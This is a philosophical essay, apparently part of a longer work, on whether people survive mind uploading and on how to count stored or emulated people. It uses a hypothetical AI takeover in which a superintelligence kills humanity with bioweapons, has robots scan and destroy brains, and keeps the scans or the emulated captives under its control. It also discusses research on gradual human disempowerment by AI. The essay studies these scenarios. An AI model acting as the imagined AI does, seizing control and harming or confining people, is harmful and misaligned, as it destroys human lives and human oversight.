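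Barry Dainton argues that a person survives as long as their capacity for consciousness continues without a break. They need not be conscious the whole time, so they can survive dreamless sleep. The woman who falls asleep is the same person as the woman who wakes if, had she been conscious all night, her experiences would have formed a single stream, with each moment flowing into the next. Gradual uploading passes this test, but destructive uploading does not. Ruth also fails it, because between her death and 2040 there was no system that could have been conscious.

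The "had she been conscious" clause is open to challenge. An unbroken night might have had one subject while the actual, interrupted night had two, in which case the imagined stream settles nothing about the actual night. Wiley, who writes about mind uploading, would drop the requirement of continuity over time and base a person's identity on the memories present at a single moment.

Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives another argument against the idea of a broken stream. Some people fear that uploading would bring oblivion and that somebody else would wake up afterwards. Bensinger replies that if a machine destroyed you and built a copy elsewhere, it would feel exactly like stepping through a doorway, because no physical difference could make the two feel different. The first emulation does notice nothing odd. But Dainton can point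 to a physical difference, because someone in a doorway has a working brain throughout and Ruth had none for ten years. A smooth transition also doesn't settle whether Ruth survived, since a new person with her memories would find it just as smooth.

### Chalmers's arguments for pessimism and optimism

Chalmers gives one argument that people survive uploading and one that they don't. The pessimistic argument starts with a procedure that leaves the original unharmed. In his example, a machine uploaded Dave yesterday, and there are now two conscious beings, BioDave with the old body and DigiDave in the computer.

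1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

The first premise fits how we would treat the two. BioDave would keep Dave's friends and possessions, and the natural explanation is that he is Dave. The second premise is plausible because it is hard to see how destroying one being could turn another into Dave.

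The optimistic argument starts with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do the same job. After a hundred months, none of his biological brain is left.

1. Dave survives gradual uploading.
2. If Dave survives gradual uploading, he survives instant uploading.
3. So Dave survives instant uploading.

The argument for the first premise goes month by month. Dave₁ is the man after one month, Dave₂ is the man after two, and so on. If each is identical to the one before, then Dave₁₀₀ is identical to Dave. Anyone who denies this has to identify a step at which he stopped being Dave. Since the steps can be as small as one neuron, they would have to say that losing a single neuron can kill. The argument for the second premise is that the replacement could be sped up from months to hours, then to minutes and seconds. At no point does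 the increase in speed seem to turn survival into death, and instant uploading is the limit of that increase.

The two conclusions contradict each other, so at least one premise is false. An optimist can reject the pessimist's second premise by making survival depend on whether a better candidate for being the original person exists, or can treat nondestructive uploading as one person dividing into two. A pessimist can answer the gradual argument by saying that survival comes in degrees and that Dave fades away over the hundred months. Chalmers thinks a better reply is that the intermediate stages are essential to survival. Similarly, a ship whose planks are replaced one at a time is plausibly still the same ship, but a duplicate built from new planks is a second ship. Chalmers leans toward optimism, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading.

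Ruth's case is further from gradual uploading than Dave's. Dave's brain was working until the moment of the switch, whereas hers had stopped before the robot arrived, and then ten years went by. Chalmers doesn't think the delay matters much. He suggests that an optimist can treat someone reconstructed from old scans as if they were waking from a long coma. But the gradual case was persuasive because there was a working mind at every stage, and for Ruth there were no intermediate stages. So the gradual argument gives little support to the archive. Someone who thinks the first emulation is Ruth would do better to rely on the psychological view directly.

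Susan Schneider and Joseph Corabi doubt that people survive either kind of uploading. They point out that an uploaded person could be in Australia at one moment and in the United States at the next without passing through the places in between, and objects don't behave like that. They find the same jump in gradual uploading, when the computer assembles the data and the copy comes to life. They also argue that if a gradual process can carry a stream of consciousness to one place, it could carry the same stream to two places.

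Chalmers answered that some objects do jump. A university can move to another town by decree, and might be located nowhere for a while during the move. An optimist about Ruth needs to allow the same for her. Gradual uploading, as he describes it, has no moment of assembly, because a complete working system, part neurons and part silicon, exists throughout. In a later chapter, Schneider and Corabi were still pessimistic about both kinds of uploading.

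The university is a good counterexample to a general rule about objects. But whether it is the same university after a move depends largely on what people agree to count as the same institution. If persons are like that too, then whether Ruth survived is also partly a matter of agreement, and few people who hope to survive an upload would be satisfied with that.

### What changes when the second emulation starts

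Until the second emulation wakes, anyone who holds the psychological view and accepts any reliable cause of psychological continuity can say that the first emulation is Ruth. Once both are awake, the second has an equally good claim to be Ruth.

The two women can't both be Ruth in the ordinary sense of identity. Two things identical to a third are identical to each other, so if both women were Ruth, they would be the same woman. But they are in different rooms having different thoughts, and the AI could delete one and leave the other running. The Oxford Uehiro Centre compares uploads to identical twins, which form when an early embryo splits in two. Neither twin is numerically identical to the other or to the embryo they came from.

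The simplest response is to add a rule against branching, as Parfit did in his definition. Under this rule, if two later people are continuous with Ruth, neither is Ruth. But it is unclear when the rule takes effect. If it applies only after branching occurs, the first emulation was Ruth for a month, and then Ruth ceased to exist because a program started on another machine. If it also applies before branching occurs, the first emulation was never Ruth, although nobody could have known that during the month. Either way, whether the first emulation is Ruth depends on something that never affected her.

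Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory is a more flexible version of the rule. A person continues as whichever later being is most closely related to them, as long as it is close enough and nothing else is equally close. Nozick illustrated this with the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove into exile. In his hypothetical, three members keep meeting in Istanbul, believe that all the others are dead, and seem to be the Vienna Circle. Then they learn that nine others have been meeting in America all along, which means the Istanbul group was only an offshoot.

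With Ruth's body gone, the first emulation has no rival for a month, so she is Ruth if a scanned mind is close enough. Once the second emulation starts, which one is Ruth depends on what we count as closeness. The second is more like Ruth at her death, because she hasn't had an extra month of experience, but the first has been running longer. If these balance, or if the AI had started both at the same moment, there is a tie and Ruth continues as neither. Chalmers notes that some people find it unacceptable for one's survival to depend on outside facts in this way.

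David Lewis kept the ordinary logic of identity but gave up the assumption that there was only one Ruth to begin with. He regarded a person as a series of momentary stages, as a road is a series of stretches. Two roads can share a stretch before they divide, and two people can share all their stages up to a certain point. On this account, two people shared Ruth's body for forty years, each of them survives, and the name "Ruth" was ambiguous all along. The drawback is that the number of people alive in 2030 depends on what the AI does in 2040. If it ran every scan twice, sixteen billion people were alive before the attack. Lewis softened this consequence by suggesting that we ordinarily count people who share their present stage as one.

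Michael Cerullo accepts branching more directly. In his theory of branching identity, consciousness continues wherever the psychological structure does, even in two places at once. Starting the second emulation therefore doesn't harm the first, which is surely what most people would want to say. But Cerullo has to explain how two women can both be the same person as Ruth when one could outlive the other, and critics think Parfit handles such cases at least as well without that extra claim.

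Another way to allow for copies is to distinguish types from tokens. A novel is a type, and the copies in the shops are its tokens, so burning one copy doesn't destroy the novel. Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, argues that both type and token matter in personal identity, and that uploading saves the type but loses the token. On this view, the particular woman Ruth is gone, but her type has one token in 2040 and two a month later. Walker thinks there can be good reason to accept that trade, though it may not have comforted Ruth if she hoped to wake up again herself.

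Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is a psychological relation, which he called relation R, rather than identity. He imagined that his body is fatally injured and that surgeons transplant one half of his brain into each of his two brothers, whose own brains have been destroyed. If only one half had taken, he would have survived, since people do survive with half a brain. Both halves take, so there are two people with his character and apparent memories, and he can't be identical to both. Yet it would be absurd to consider this as bad as death, because his relation to each of them lacks nothing it would have had if the other transplant had failed. On Parfit's view, identity is just the word we use when relation R holds one to one.

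By Parfit's argument, Ruth loses nothing important when the second emulation is made. She is no longer identical to anyone, but each of the two women has what Ruth had reason to care about. The argument is persuasive about division, where it is hard to say what has gone wrong. It doesn't prove that a scan gives you as much as half a living brain does, and Unger would say a scan gives you much less. Relation R also may not deserve the concern we used to have for our own survival. If there is no deep fact about whether the emulation is Ruth, it isn't obvious why a causal chain through a memory bank should give Ruth a special reason to care about the emulation. Perhaps we care about such relations only because we took them to be signs of something deeper.

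If Parfit is right, it was a mistake to tie the end of humanity to the end of every human person. If a person cannot survive as two copies, an AI that ran every scan twice would have ended every scanned person, while an AI that ran each scan once would not. Few people would consider the first outcome a catastrophe and the second a rescue.

### The emulation's own testimony

When the first emulation says "I'm Ruth, I'm still here", she is sincere and it would be cruel to dismiss her, but her statement doesn't prove that Ruth survived.

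An accurate scan includes Ruth's belief that she is Ruth, so whoever wakes up from it will have that belief. The emulation will say that she is Ruth whether Ruth survived or died and was replaced by a new person with her memories. A reader who thought before the run that there was a 40% chance of survival should therefore still think so after hearing her. Her testimony does support the accuracy of the scan, particularly if she can tell us things about Ruth's life that the AI had no other way of finding out.

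Nondestructive uploading makes the mistake easy to see. An article from Carboncopies says the upload will feel sure that he is the original person, preserved by the procedure, while the person still in the original body will be equally sure that it failed. Both are sincere, so sincerity can't show which of them is right. The same goes for the two emulations of Ruth, each of whom might dispute the other's claim to be her.

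In defending gradual uploading, Chalmers says that people who have undergone it will report that everything seems the same, and that most of their friends and relatives will come to believe them. He is probably right that they will be believed, but this belief is no better evidence of survival than the testimony it is based on. The race ending lacks even this evidence, because no friends or relatives are left to convince.

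If the emulation is conscious and has Ruth's memories, she can suffer and have plans whether or not she is Ruth, and it is wrong to mistreat her in either case.

### What surveys show

The best figures on philosophers' views come from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. Its organizers invited 7,685 academic philosophers, mostly at universities in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed it. PhilPeople's *Survey questions* lists the uploading question as "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" The teleportation question read "Teletransporter (new matter): survival or death?" The figures below are for respondents who accepted or leaned toward each answer, and leave out those who skipped the question or didn't know the issue well enough.

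| Question | Answered | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind uploading | About 1,000 | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |
| Teletransporter | About 1,600 | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |

The organizers asked all respondents about the teletransporter but assigned the uploading question to only a sixth of them, chosen at random. Others could volunteer to answer it, though they don't seem to have distorted the result much. Among those assigned the question, 24.7% chose survival and 51.7% chose death, with people who skipped it included in the total.

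The majority for death is weaker evidence about Ruth than it looks. Some respondents probably chose death because they doubt that an emulation would be conscious, whereas we are assuming that it would be. In the same survey, only 39% accepted or leaned toward the view that some future AI systems will be conscious. The teletransporter question largely avoids that doubt because the new body is flesh and blood, and death's lead over survival shrinks from 27 percentage points to 5. The phrase "brain replaced" also leaves open whether the brain is replaced neuron by neuron or all at once, which on Weber's view could determine whether the person survives. Carroll (2009) made a similar complaint in *Who Are You?* about the teletransporter question in the earlier 2009 survey, which gave philosophers no further detail.

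In 2020, 43.7% of respondents favored a psychological view of personal identity and 19.1% a biological one. Another 14.9% chose a "further-fact" view, on which identity involves something beyond bodily and psychological continuity, such as having the same soul. If that is right, no examination of the file or the emulation could tell us whether Ruth is back. Chalmers reports how each group answered the teletransporter question in the 2009 survey of 931 philosophers. Of those who favored a psychological view, 67% chose survival and 22% death. The figures were 12% and 70% for the biological view, and 33% and 47% for the further-fact view. So someone's general theory is a good guide to their answer but doesn't determine it, as we would expect if people who hold a psychological view disagree about the right kind of cause.

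Experiments on ordinary people have tended to test whether they approve of uploading rather than whether they believe they would survive it. Sotala (2018), in *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology*, summarizes four studies, with 952 participants in total, of what predicts moral disapproval of uploading. People who cared about purity and were easily disgusted by sexual matters condemned it more, while people who feared death or condemned suicide were more accepting. The finding about suicide doesn't establish that its opponents see uploading as something other than killing oneself, because someone could think that uploading works perfectly and still find it repugnant, so approval is a poor guide to beliefs about survival.

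A study led by the psychologist John Protzko addressed identity more directly by asking whether obligations such as debts follow a person's mind or body when the two separate. UC Santa Barbara reports that the answer depends on who is asked. This is some evidence that people don't share a single common-sense theory of identity. Even so, a bank might pursue an emulation for Ruth's debts for practical reasons, without believing that she is Ruth.

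Cryosphere Press' *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2* includes a rough version of Parfit's question about what matters. 43% of respondents said they cared as much about the person they would be 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves now. The blogger who reported this found it baffling. People who answer surveys about cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) are unlikely to be typical.

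Surveys like these show that the question is still open among people who know the arguments. They are also relevant to what "died" means in ordinary English. If most speakers would call what happened to Ruth death, a headline saying that everyone died is accurate, whatever philosophers eventually decide. But surveys can't show whether Ruth survived. The fact that 27.5% of philosophers chose survival doesn't mean that an emulated person has a 27.5% chance of being the original. How to weigh the theories against one another is a separate problem.

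### Verdicts on Ruth

The table gives the verdict of each theory on Ruth, first while one emulation is running and then after the second has started.

| Theory | One emulation | Two emulations |
|---|---|---|
| Biological view (Olson) | Died | Died |
| Continuing physical basis for the mind (Unger) | Died | Died |
| Continuous capacity for consciousness (Dainton) | Died | Died |
| Psychological view, normal cause required | Died | Died |
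| Psychological view, any reliable cause, no branching | Survived | Died |
| Closest continuer (Nozick) | Survived, if a scanned mind is close enough | Died if the two are tied, otherwise survived as the closer one |
| People who share stages (Lewis) | Survived | Survived |
| Branching identity (Cerullo) | Survived | Survived |
| Type and token (Walker) | No identity, but much of what matters is kept | No identity, but much of what matters is kept |
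| Relation R (Parfit) | Survived | No identity, but what matters is kept |

Lewis and Cerullo address the cause of continuity somewhat differently from Parfit, and their rows are based on the assumption that a scan is a suitable cause. In the row for the psychological view without branching, "died" means only that nobody in 2040 is identical to Ruth. Someone who holds that view can also accept Parfit's claim about what matters, and would then accept his verdict.

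In the hour-per-century case and the two cases with a million emulations, only one copy of each person runs at a time, so the middle column applies. Under the first four theories in the table, everyone who lived before the attack is dead in these cases, and the emulations are new people. Under the theories marked "survived" in that column, the hour-per-century case has up to eight billion survivors, and the other two have a million each.

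Under a rule against branching, the people in cases 4 and 5 also differ in how safe they are. The AI could end the existence of the million under its control, as the people they were, by starting a second copy of each, without switching anyone off. To stay safe, the million who govern themselves would need to control every copy of their files as well as the power supply.

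## Testing whether stored or rarely run people are alive

Ruth died in 2030, and her first emulation woke in 2040. Suppose the emulation is Ruth, as several theories of identity allow. For the ten years in between, her mind was only a file that no computer was running, and it isn't clear whether she existed during that time. If she did, the sealed archive may hold eight billion people, but otherwise it holds none.

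Biological definitions of life can't settle whether stored or rarely run people are alive, because an emulation never eats or breathes and so fails them even while running. For emulated people, running has to take the place of metabolism. We are already assuming that a running emulation is conscious, so it is alive in the sense that matters here. It is unclear whether scans that have stopped running or have never started are alive in that sense.

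### Three answers about an idle scan

One answer is that Ruth was dormant in 2035. She existed the whole time, as a patient does under general anesthetic, and the AI woke her by running the file.

Another view is that Ruth existed intermittently. If a watchmaker takes a watch apart and reassembles it that evening, we can say that the watch stopped existing for an afternoon and then came back. On this view, Ruth likewise existed until 2030, did not exist for ten years, and then came back.

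Alternatively, the file may only ever have been a description, just as an architect's plans, however complete, are not a house anyone can live in. If so, a person comes into existence when a computer runs the file, and whether that person is Ruth depends on which theory of identity is correct.

Someone who believes in intermittent existence and someone who regards the file as a description may disagree about who woke up in 2040, but they agree that nobody was alive in the archive in 2035. Only the dormancy answer implies that the sealed archive contains living people, so it needs the closest examination.

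### Anesthesia, frozen embryos and dried animals

In some surgery, doctors cool the patient until the heart stops and the brain shows no electrical activity. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026), in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, note that patients routinely recover full neurological function after 30 minutes in this state. So a person's mental life can apparently stop altogether without ending the person, which seems to favor dormancy. General anesthesia also seems to favor it, since nobody thinks patients stop existing when they lose consciousness, but the comparison is weaker because an anesthetized brain is still active in many ways and an idle file isn't.

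Some animals stop even more completely. A tardigrade, a tiny creature with eight legs, can dry out, cease to metabolize as far as anyone can tell, and return to normal when it gets wet. Gilmore, in *What it is to die*, uses a dried tardigrade to set out a paradox. Each of these statements is tempting, but they can't all be true:

1. The tardigrade is not alive.
2. The tardigrade is not dead.
3. Everything is either alive or dead.

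The philosopher Steven Luper rejects the first statement. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002, revised 2026), he suggests calling a frozen embryo "viable" but not "vital". It keeps its capacity for the processes of life without using it, and Luper thinks having that capacity is enough for being alive. Fred Feldman rejects the third statement and holds that a dormant organism is neither alive nor dead. Gilmore agrees with Feldman, arguing that living is like digesting or photosynthesizing, which a thing does only while the process is under way. In *Notes to The Definition of Death* (2021), DeGrazia thinks a frozen human in suspended animation would also seem "neither alive nor dead".

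Luper and Feldman's disagreement is partly about the word "alive". Both deny that the frozen embryo is dead, and neither would say that thawing it brings it back from the dead. If an idle scan is like a frozen embryo, Ruth wasn't dead in 2035, whichever of them is right about the word.

Existing is different from being alive. Feldman thinks that people can go on existing for a while after death, as corpses. Even this view doesn't imply that Ruth still exists in the archive, because a scan is not her corpse. The biological view, which Olson (2004) defends in *Animalism and the Corpse Problem*, allows that a frozen body could be a person in suspended animation, but a scan isn't an organism.

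### Why a file differs from a stopped body

In each of these examples, the same thing that stops later starts again. A tardigrade needs water from outside, but its own cells then revive it. A scan on a disk doesn't run itself when the power comes on, because a processor has to read it and carry out every step.

On Gilmore's account, an organism's capacity to live depends on its internal condition. Gilmore compares a dormant organism to a computer that is switched off but in perfect working order. A stored scan is more like data that someone might load into such a computer. By this standard, the scan has no capacity for thought, though a machine with that capacity could use it.

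The AI could also print the scan. The paper would fill many warehouses, but it would carry the same information as the disk, and a computer could start Ruth from either. Hardly anyone would say that the warehouses contained a sleeping woman. If the printout is only a description, it is hard to see why the disk should be more than that. A dried tardigrade is different, because wetting a printed description of one would not revive it.

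Luper considers a device that chops him into atoms, stores them, and later puts them all back in place. He is sure he would not be alive while his atoms were in storage, and adds that he would not even exist. If he came back at all, his life would be restored, not revived, because only something still alive can revive. The archive keeps less of Ruth than this device would keep of Luper, since her atoms are gone and only a record of their arrangement remains.

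A paused emulation is the strongest candidate for a dormant emulated person. Suppose a computer is running Ruth's emulation, and the AI stops the computer's clock for a minute. The machine is intact and will continue from the same step when the clock restarts, so it is very like Gilmore's switched-off computer. It would be reasonable to say that Ruth is still there. There are many intermediate arrangements between this machine and a disk on a shelf, and no obvious point at which a dormant person becomes a mere description. But the sealed archive is at the far end of the range from the paused machine, because nobody has ever run its files.

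### Information-theoretic death

Supporters of cryonics have a definition of death, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed in 1992, that seems more favorable to the archive. According to Merkle's *Information-Theoretic Death*, people are dead when the structures that encoded their memory and personality are so disrupted that it is "no longer possible in principle to recover them". By this definition, people are not dead if those structures could in principle be recovered, even if no existing technology could recover them.

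Merkle distinguishes information-theoretic death from clinical and legal death. A court may declare a sailor legally dead while he is alive on a desert island. A patient whose heart has just stopped may be clinically dead with the brain's structure almost intact. Merkle compares this patient to a computer that has fallen from a seventh-floor window and no longer works. The pattern on its disk survives, so with enough effort someone could repair the machine with its memory intact. Someone who has a heart attack and is then cremated is dead by the information-theoretic standard as well.

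The definition is meant to improve on medical criteria, which Merkle thinks summarize what doctors can't yet treat. It also fits digital records well. A physical object of limited size can be described in a limited number of bits, so Merkle argues that a digital description could capture a mind fully, much as an MP3 file captures a piece of music.

By this definition, nobody in the sealed archive is dead, given our assumption that the scans are accurate. It doesn't matter that the robots destroyed the brains or that the AI will never run the files, because recovery is still possible in principle. If the AI wiped every copy in 2100, eight billion people would die that year, seventy years after the bioweapons.

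However, someone who isn't dead in Merkle's sense isn't necessarily alive. Gilmore describes a frozen bacterium whose chromosome breaks into pieces. If it thawed, it would rot, but a sufficiently advanced technology could presumably repair it. Gilmore concludes that the bacterium died when the damage occurred, just as a wrecked car is broken even if a mechanic could fix it. Merkle's own comparisons support this conclusion, since the computer on the pavement isn't working and no music plays while an MP3 file is only stored on a disk.

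Merkle also describes death as the point at which the obligation to look after a patient ends. In that sense, the definition is good advice about when to give up on someone. It would give a rescuer who found the archive a strong reason not to erase it, but that reason isn't evidence that anyone is alive in the files.

### Irreversible and permanent loss

Doctors face a similar question when they decide how soon after a cardiac arrest a patient is dead. US states base their laws on a model act that defines death as the "irreversible" loss of circulation and breathing, or of all functions of the brain. Ruth has been dead since 2030 under that definition, because a robot destroyed her brain. To apply the definition to the archive, we have to ask instead whether her conscious life has ended irreversibly or could resume on any hardware.

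"Irreversible" is harder to apply than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* describes a patient whose circulation a bypass machine could restore. One might say doctors "cannot" reverse the patient's condition because the hospital has no such machine, or because the patient has refused resuscitation.

*The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ Donation* explains the neurologist James Bernat's distinction between irreversible and permanent loss of function. He calls a loss irreversible if no known technology can restore the function, and permanent if the function will not return, either by itself or because somebody intervenes. Every irreversible loss is therefore permanent, but a loss can be permanent merely because nobody tries to reverse it.

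Organ donation depends on this difference. After doctors withdraw life support and the heart stops, surgeons typically wait five minutes to be sure it won't restart by itself. Doctors could often restart it but have decided not to. Procaccio, Glazier and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death*, surveyed 42 experts from 18 countries, who agreed on defining death as the permanent absence of brain function. They took "permanent" to mean that the function won't resume by itself and nobody will restore it.

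Critics object that this test makes death depend on people's plans. *Death, unity, and the brain* argues that the test can become self-fulfilling, because a decision not to restart the heart helps ensure that it stays stopped. *Death, organ transplantation and medical practice* considers two patients in similar physical states just after cardiac arrest, only one of whom has refused resuscitation. Doctors pronounce that patient dead and try to resuscitate the other. The article denies that this distinction is arbitrary, but the example shows why people worry that it might be.

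### Whether death can depend on what happens later

This medical dispute also affects whether archived people count as dead. If death requires irreversible loss, the eight billion people in the archive with a chance of revival are not dead in 2035, because the AI has the technology to run them, and neither are the people in the sealed archive. If permanent loss is enough, everyone in the sealed archive is dead, since by stipulation nobody will ever run those files, but whether the people in the other archive are dead in 2035 depends on what the AI does later.

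If the AI runs all the scans in 2500, the loss was only temporary and the people were not dead in 2035, but if it erases the scans in 2500 instead, they had been dead since 2030. The two histories could be identical until 2499, so even someone who knew every fact about 2035 could not tell whether these people were dead.

*The ethics of donation and transplantation* argues that the permanence standard suggests backward causation, since a future event seems to determine whether someone is dead now. Gilmore makes a related point about capacity with two examples. In the first, a man falls into an icy lake in 2020, as his great-grandfather did in 1920, and their bodies match atom for atom. Only the man in 2020 could benefit from modern resuscitation. It would be odd if that made the great-grandfather dead and the man in 2020 not dead, when their bodies are identical. In the second, a dormant organism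 lies under a cliff, and the decay of a uranium atom far above it makes a rockfall certain. If the organism died once its revival became impossible, it would die seconds before the rock touched it. Similarly, if the AI irrevocably decided in 2100 to erase the archive in 2200, it would be odd to say that eight billion people died at the moment of the decision.

The permanence standard needn't involve backward causation. Whether a goal in the tenth minute is the winning goal depends on the rest of the match, even though later play doesn't change the goal itself. "Permanently dead" can be the same kind of description. But then it describes what eventually happens to someone, when we wanted to know who is alive in 2035.

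*The Terminus of the Self* distinguishes "dead" meaning not functioning from "dead" meaning irreversibly so. Everyone in the archive has stopped functioning in 2035, whatever happens in 2500. Den Hartogh (2019), in *When are you dead enough to be a donor?*, argues that our concept of death is indeterminate, so we can make it exact only by stipulation, and we should give reasons for what we stipulate. We have a good reason to count people as alive only if they are functioning now, perhaps with an exception for those who are dormant and intact, because the count then doesn't change retroactively when the AI changes its plans. By that rule nobody is alive in either archive in 2035, although people in one of them might live again.

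### Surveys about preserved brains

Two surveys by the same research team give some idea of what experts expect from preserved brains. The headline figures are about 40% for neuroscientists and 25% for doctors, but neither is the probability that people in an archive have survived.

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 312 neuroscientists. The median respondent gave a 41% probability that a laboratory animal's brain, successfully fixed with chemicals and then stored at very low temperature, would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median describes neither group well.

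The median estimate for an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behavior was 40% if researchers had recordings of brain activity only from other members of the species, and 62% if they also had recordings from the same animal while it was alive. This suggests many neuroscientists doubt that structure alone is enough. Only 12.1% of the memory specialists and 7.3% of the other neuroscientists the team reached took part, so the respondents may not be typical.

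In the later survey of 334 US doctors, the team described an elderly patient whom technicians preserve within minutes of a cardiac arrest, with tests confirming that the brain is intact down to its synapses. The doctors' median estimate was a 25.5% probability that the brain still held much of the information needed for long-term memory and personality, such that revival might be possible even in the distant future. When asked more generally whether preservation could allow some form of revival, 27.9% of doctors found it plausible and 47.0% implausible.

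Both surveys concern preserved tissue rather than an AI takeover. The robots in *AI 2027* don't start with carefully preserved patients, and a superintelligence might be able to recover more from a damaged brain than the respondents had in mind. The figures mostly bear on whether an accurate scan is possible, which we have assumed. Zeleznikow-Johnston's *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?* notes in a footnote that the team did not ask the neuroscientists whether an emulation would be conscious or would be the same person. A respondent could be certain that preservation works and still think that nobody exists in the brain until someone revives it. The post also acknowledges that its author wants preservation to work.

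### One hour per century

If the AI runs each of the eight billion scans for an hour per century, at least some people are alive some of the time. On average, about 9,100 scans are running at any moment.

If each of the eight billion scanned people runs for one hour per century, about 9,000 are running at any moment, which is the population of a small town. The archive then takes a century to accumulate as much experience as humanity had in one hour before the attack. Each person would need about 70 million years to experience eighty years of life.

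The result of a census would depend heavily on how the AI schedules the sessions. If it staggers them evenly, a census at any moment would count about 9,100 people, and one taken an hour later would count an entirely different 9,100. In a fixed rotation, each person's session overlaps with those of the same 18,000 or so people every time. Ruth would never be awake at the same time as anyone outside that group. If her son's turn came six months after hers, they could not meet however long the archive lasted.

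If the AI runs everyone at once, the average is still about 9,100, but a census finds either eight billion people or nobody.

The schedule also affects the case for dormancy. With staggered sessions, the AI needs only enough hardware for about 9,100 emulations, because it can load one person's file as soon as another's hour ends. People waiting their turn aren't loaded on any machine, so they are little different from files in the sealed archive. To run everyone at once, the AI needs hardware for eight billion. If it then keeps every emulation loaded and pauses it between sessions, the paused people are much more like dried tardigrades, and one could argue that all eight billion exist throughout the century.

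Whether this is a population depends on what we mean by the word. Eight billion distinct people return repeatedly and remember their earlier sessions. Ruth experiences no gaps in her life, because the end of one hour runs straight into the beginning of the next. But they can't do much of what a population ordinarily does. For example, raising a child to eighteen would take almost sixteen million years, even if the AI permitted it.

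With staggered sessions, about 9,100 people are alive at any time, drawn from a roll of eight billion. It seems best to give both figures, with their units, when counting survivors, so that readers can see how little each person lives and how many different people have something to lose if the AI ends the rotation.

### A million copies of one person

So far each emulation has been a different person. Suppose instead that the AI makes a million copies of Ruth's file and runs them all, each in its own simulated room. We then have to decide whether to count one person or a million.

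When an amoeba splits, philosophers agree that there are now two amoebas, though they may argue about whether the original has died, since it is gone but its life processes never stopped. Similarly, we can count the running copies of Ruth without deciding which of them, if any, is Ruth. Once one copy has heard a noise that the others haven't, there are separate streams of experience. One copy can be in pain while another is asleep, so a million running copies are a million people.

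Copies that never diverge are harder to count. If the AI gives all of them exactly the same input, they have the same thoughts at the same moments. The better count is still a million, because each computer does everything needed to support a conscious mind and none depends on the others. It would be strange if starting a machine in another building could stop the woman in this one from having an experience of her own. But the argument is less secure than it is for copies that have diverged, because switching off all but one would take away nothing that Ruth feels, so one might say there is only a single experience.

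A million Ruths would still be a very different outcome from the million distinct people in cases 4 and 5. A million people would be alive, but only one of the people who lived before the attack would continue in any way. Everyone would remember the same childhood and worry about the same son, and everybody else's memories would be missing. There would be no humans in the strict biological sense.

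### Counting files as inhabitants

Counting eight billion stored scans as eight billion living people is a mistake, because a scan could produce a person but is not already one. Similarly, census takers don't count the frozen embryos in a town's fertility clinic as part of its population, even though they could become residents.

Backups are the clearest problem for counting stored files as living people. If every file is a living person, the AI doubles the population each time it copies the archive to a second disk and kills half of it each time it deletes the copy. Counting each person once, however many files there are, avoids this. But that count only measures how many people the AI could run, and it would be the same if nobody had been alive for the past million years.

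The table compares how many people exist if every scanned person is dormant between runs and how many exist if nobody exists between runs. It counts only the scans and emulations relevant to each case.

| Case | If scanned people are dormant between runs | If nobody exists between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sealed archive | 8 billion, none conscious | None |
| 2. Archive with a chance of revival | 8 billion, none conscious so far | None so far |
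| 3. One hour per century | 8 billion, about 9,100 running on average | About 9,100 on average |
| 4. A million under AI control | 1 million | 1 million |
| 5. A million governing themselves | 1 million | 1 million |
| 6. Archive and captives | 8 billion dormant and 10,000 living | 10,000 |

The right-hand column is more plausible for files on disks, and the left-hand column is most plausible when the AI only pauses emulations that are already loaded. In cases 4 and 5 the choice makes no difference, because everyone is running all the time. If the AI kept ten backups of each person, there would still be a million people. If it deleted the backups, nobody would die, but the next hardware failure could kill someone permanently.

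## Telling disempowered survivors from an extinct humanity

The million emulated people under AI control are alive continuously, and the ten thousand captives are alive biologically, but neither group has any say in what happens to it. People usually call this disempowerment and consider it milder than extinction. It is less clear whether the word fits an archive, because there may be nobody in it to lack power.

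### Conditions for disempowerment

The best-known account of disempowerment, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), describes how people could lose control of their civilization without any AI plotting to take over. Economies and states now serve people fairly well, partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and staff the police. If AI did all of this better, people would lose most of their leverage. They would end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", which is what "disempowered" means in the paper.

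Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. They compare disempowered people to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on systems they neither understand nor influence.

Disempowered people, like cattle, are still alive. Kulveit and colleagues also write that disempowerment could lead to extinction, which makes sense only if the two are different. Some writers nevertheless count extinction as a form of disempowerment, since people who don't exist can't decide their own future. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, agrees that "nonexistence typically precludes influence", although people might leave a plan for AI systems to carry out after they were gone. But he sets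 extinction aside as a separate topic. That seems wise, because we can't use the term "disempowerment" to distinguish survivors from an extinct humanity if it covers both.

For humanity to count as disempowered, three conditions should hold, and a fourth makes the disempowerment permanent:

1. There are people now, either in living bodies or as running emulations.
2. They form a population that can last.
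3. They have lost control over their surroundings and their future.
4. They have no realistic way to regain it.

The second condition is vague, but we need something like it. If the last human alive is in a bunker with a week's food, "disempowered humanity" is a strange description. A commenter on *Levels of Doom*, an essay discussed below, recalled a harder case from an online poll, in which everyone now living dies happily of old age but no more babies are born. Humanity would then be disempowered for about a century before going extinct.

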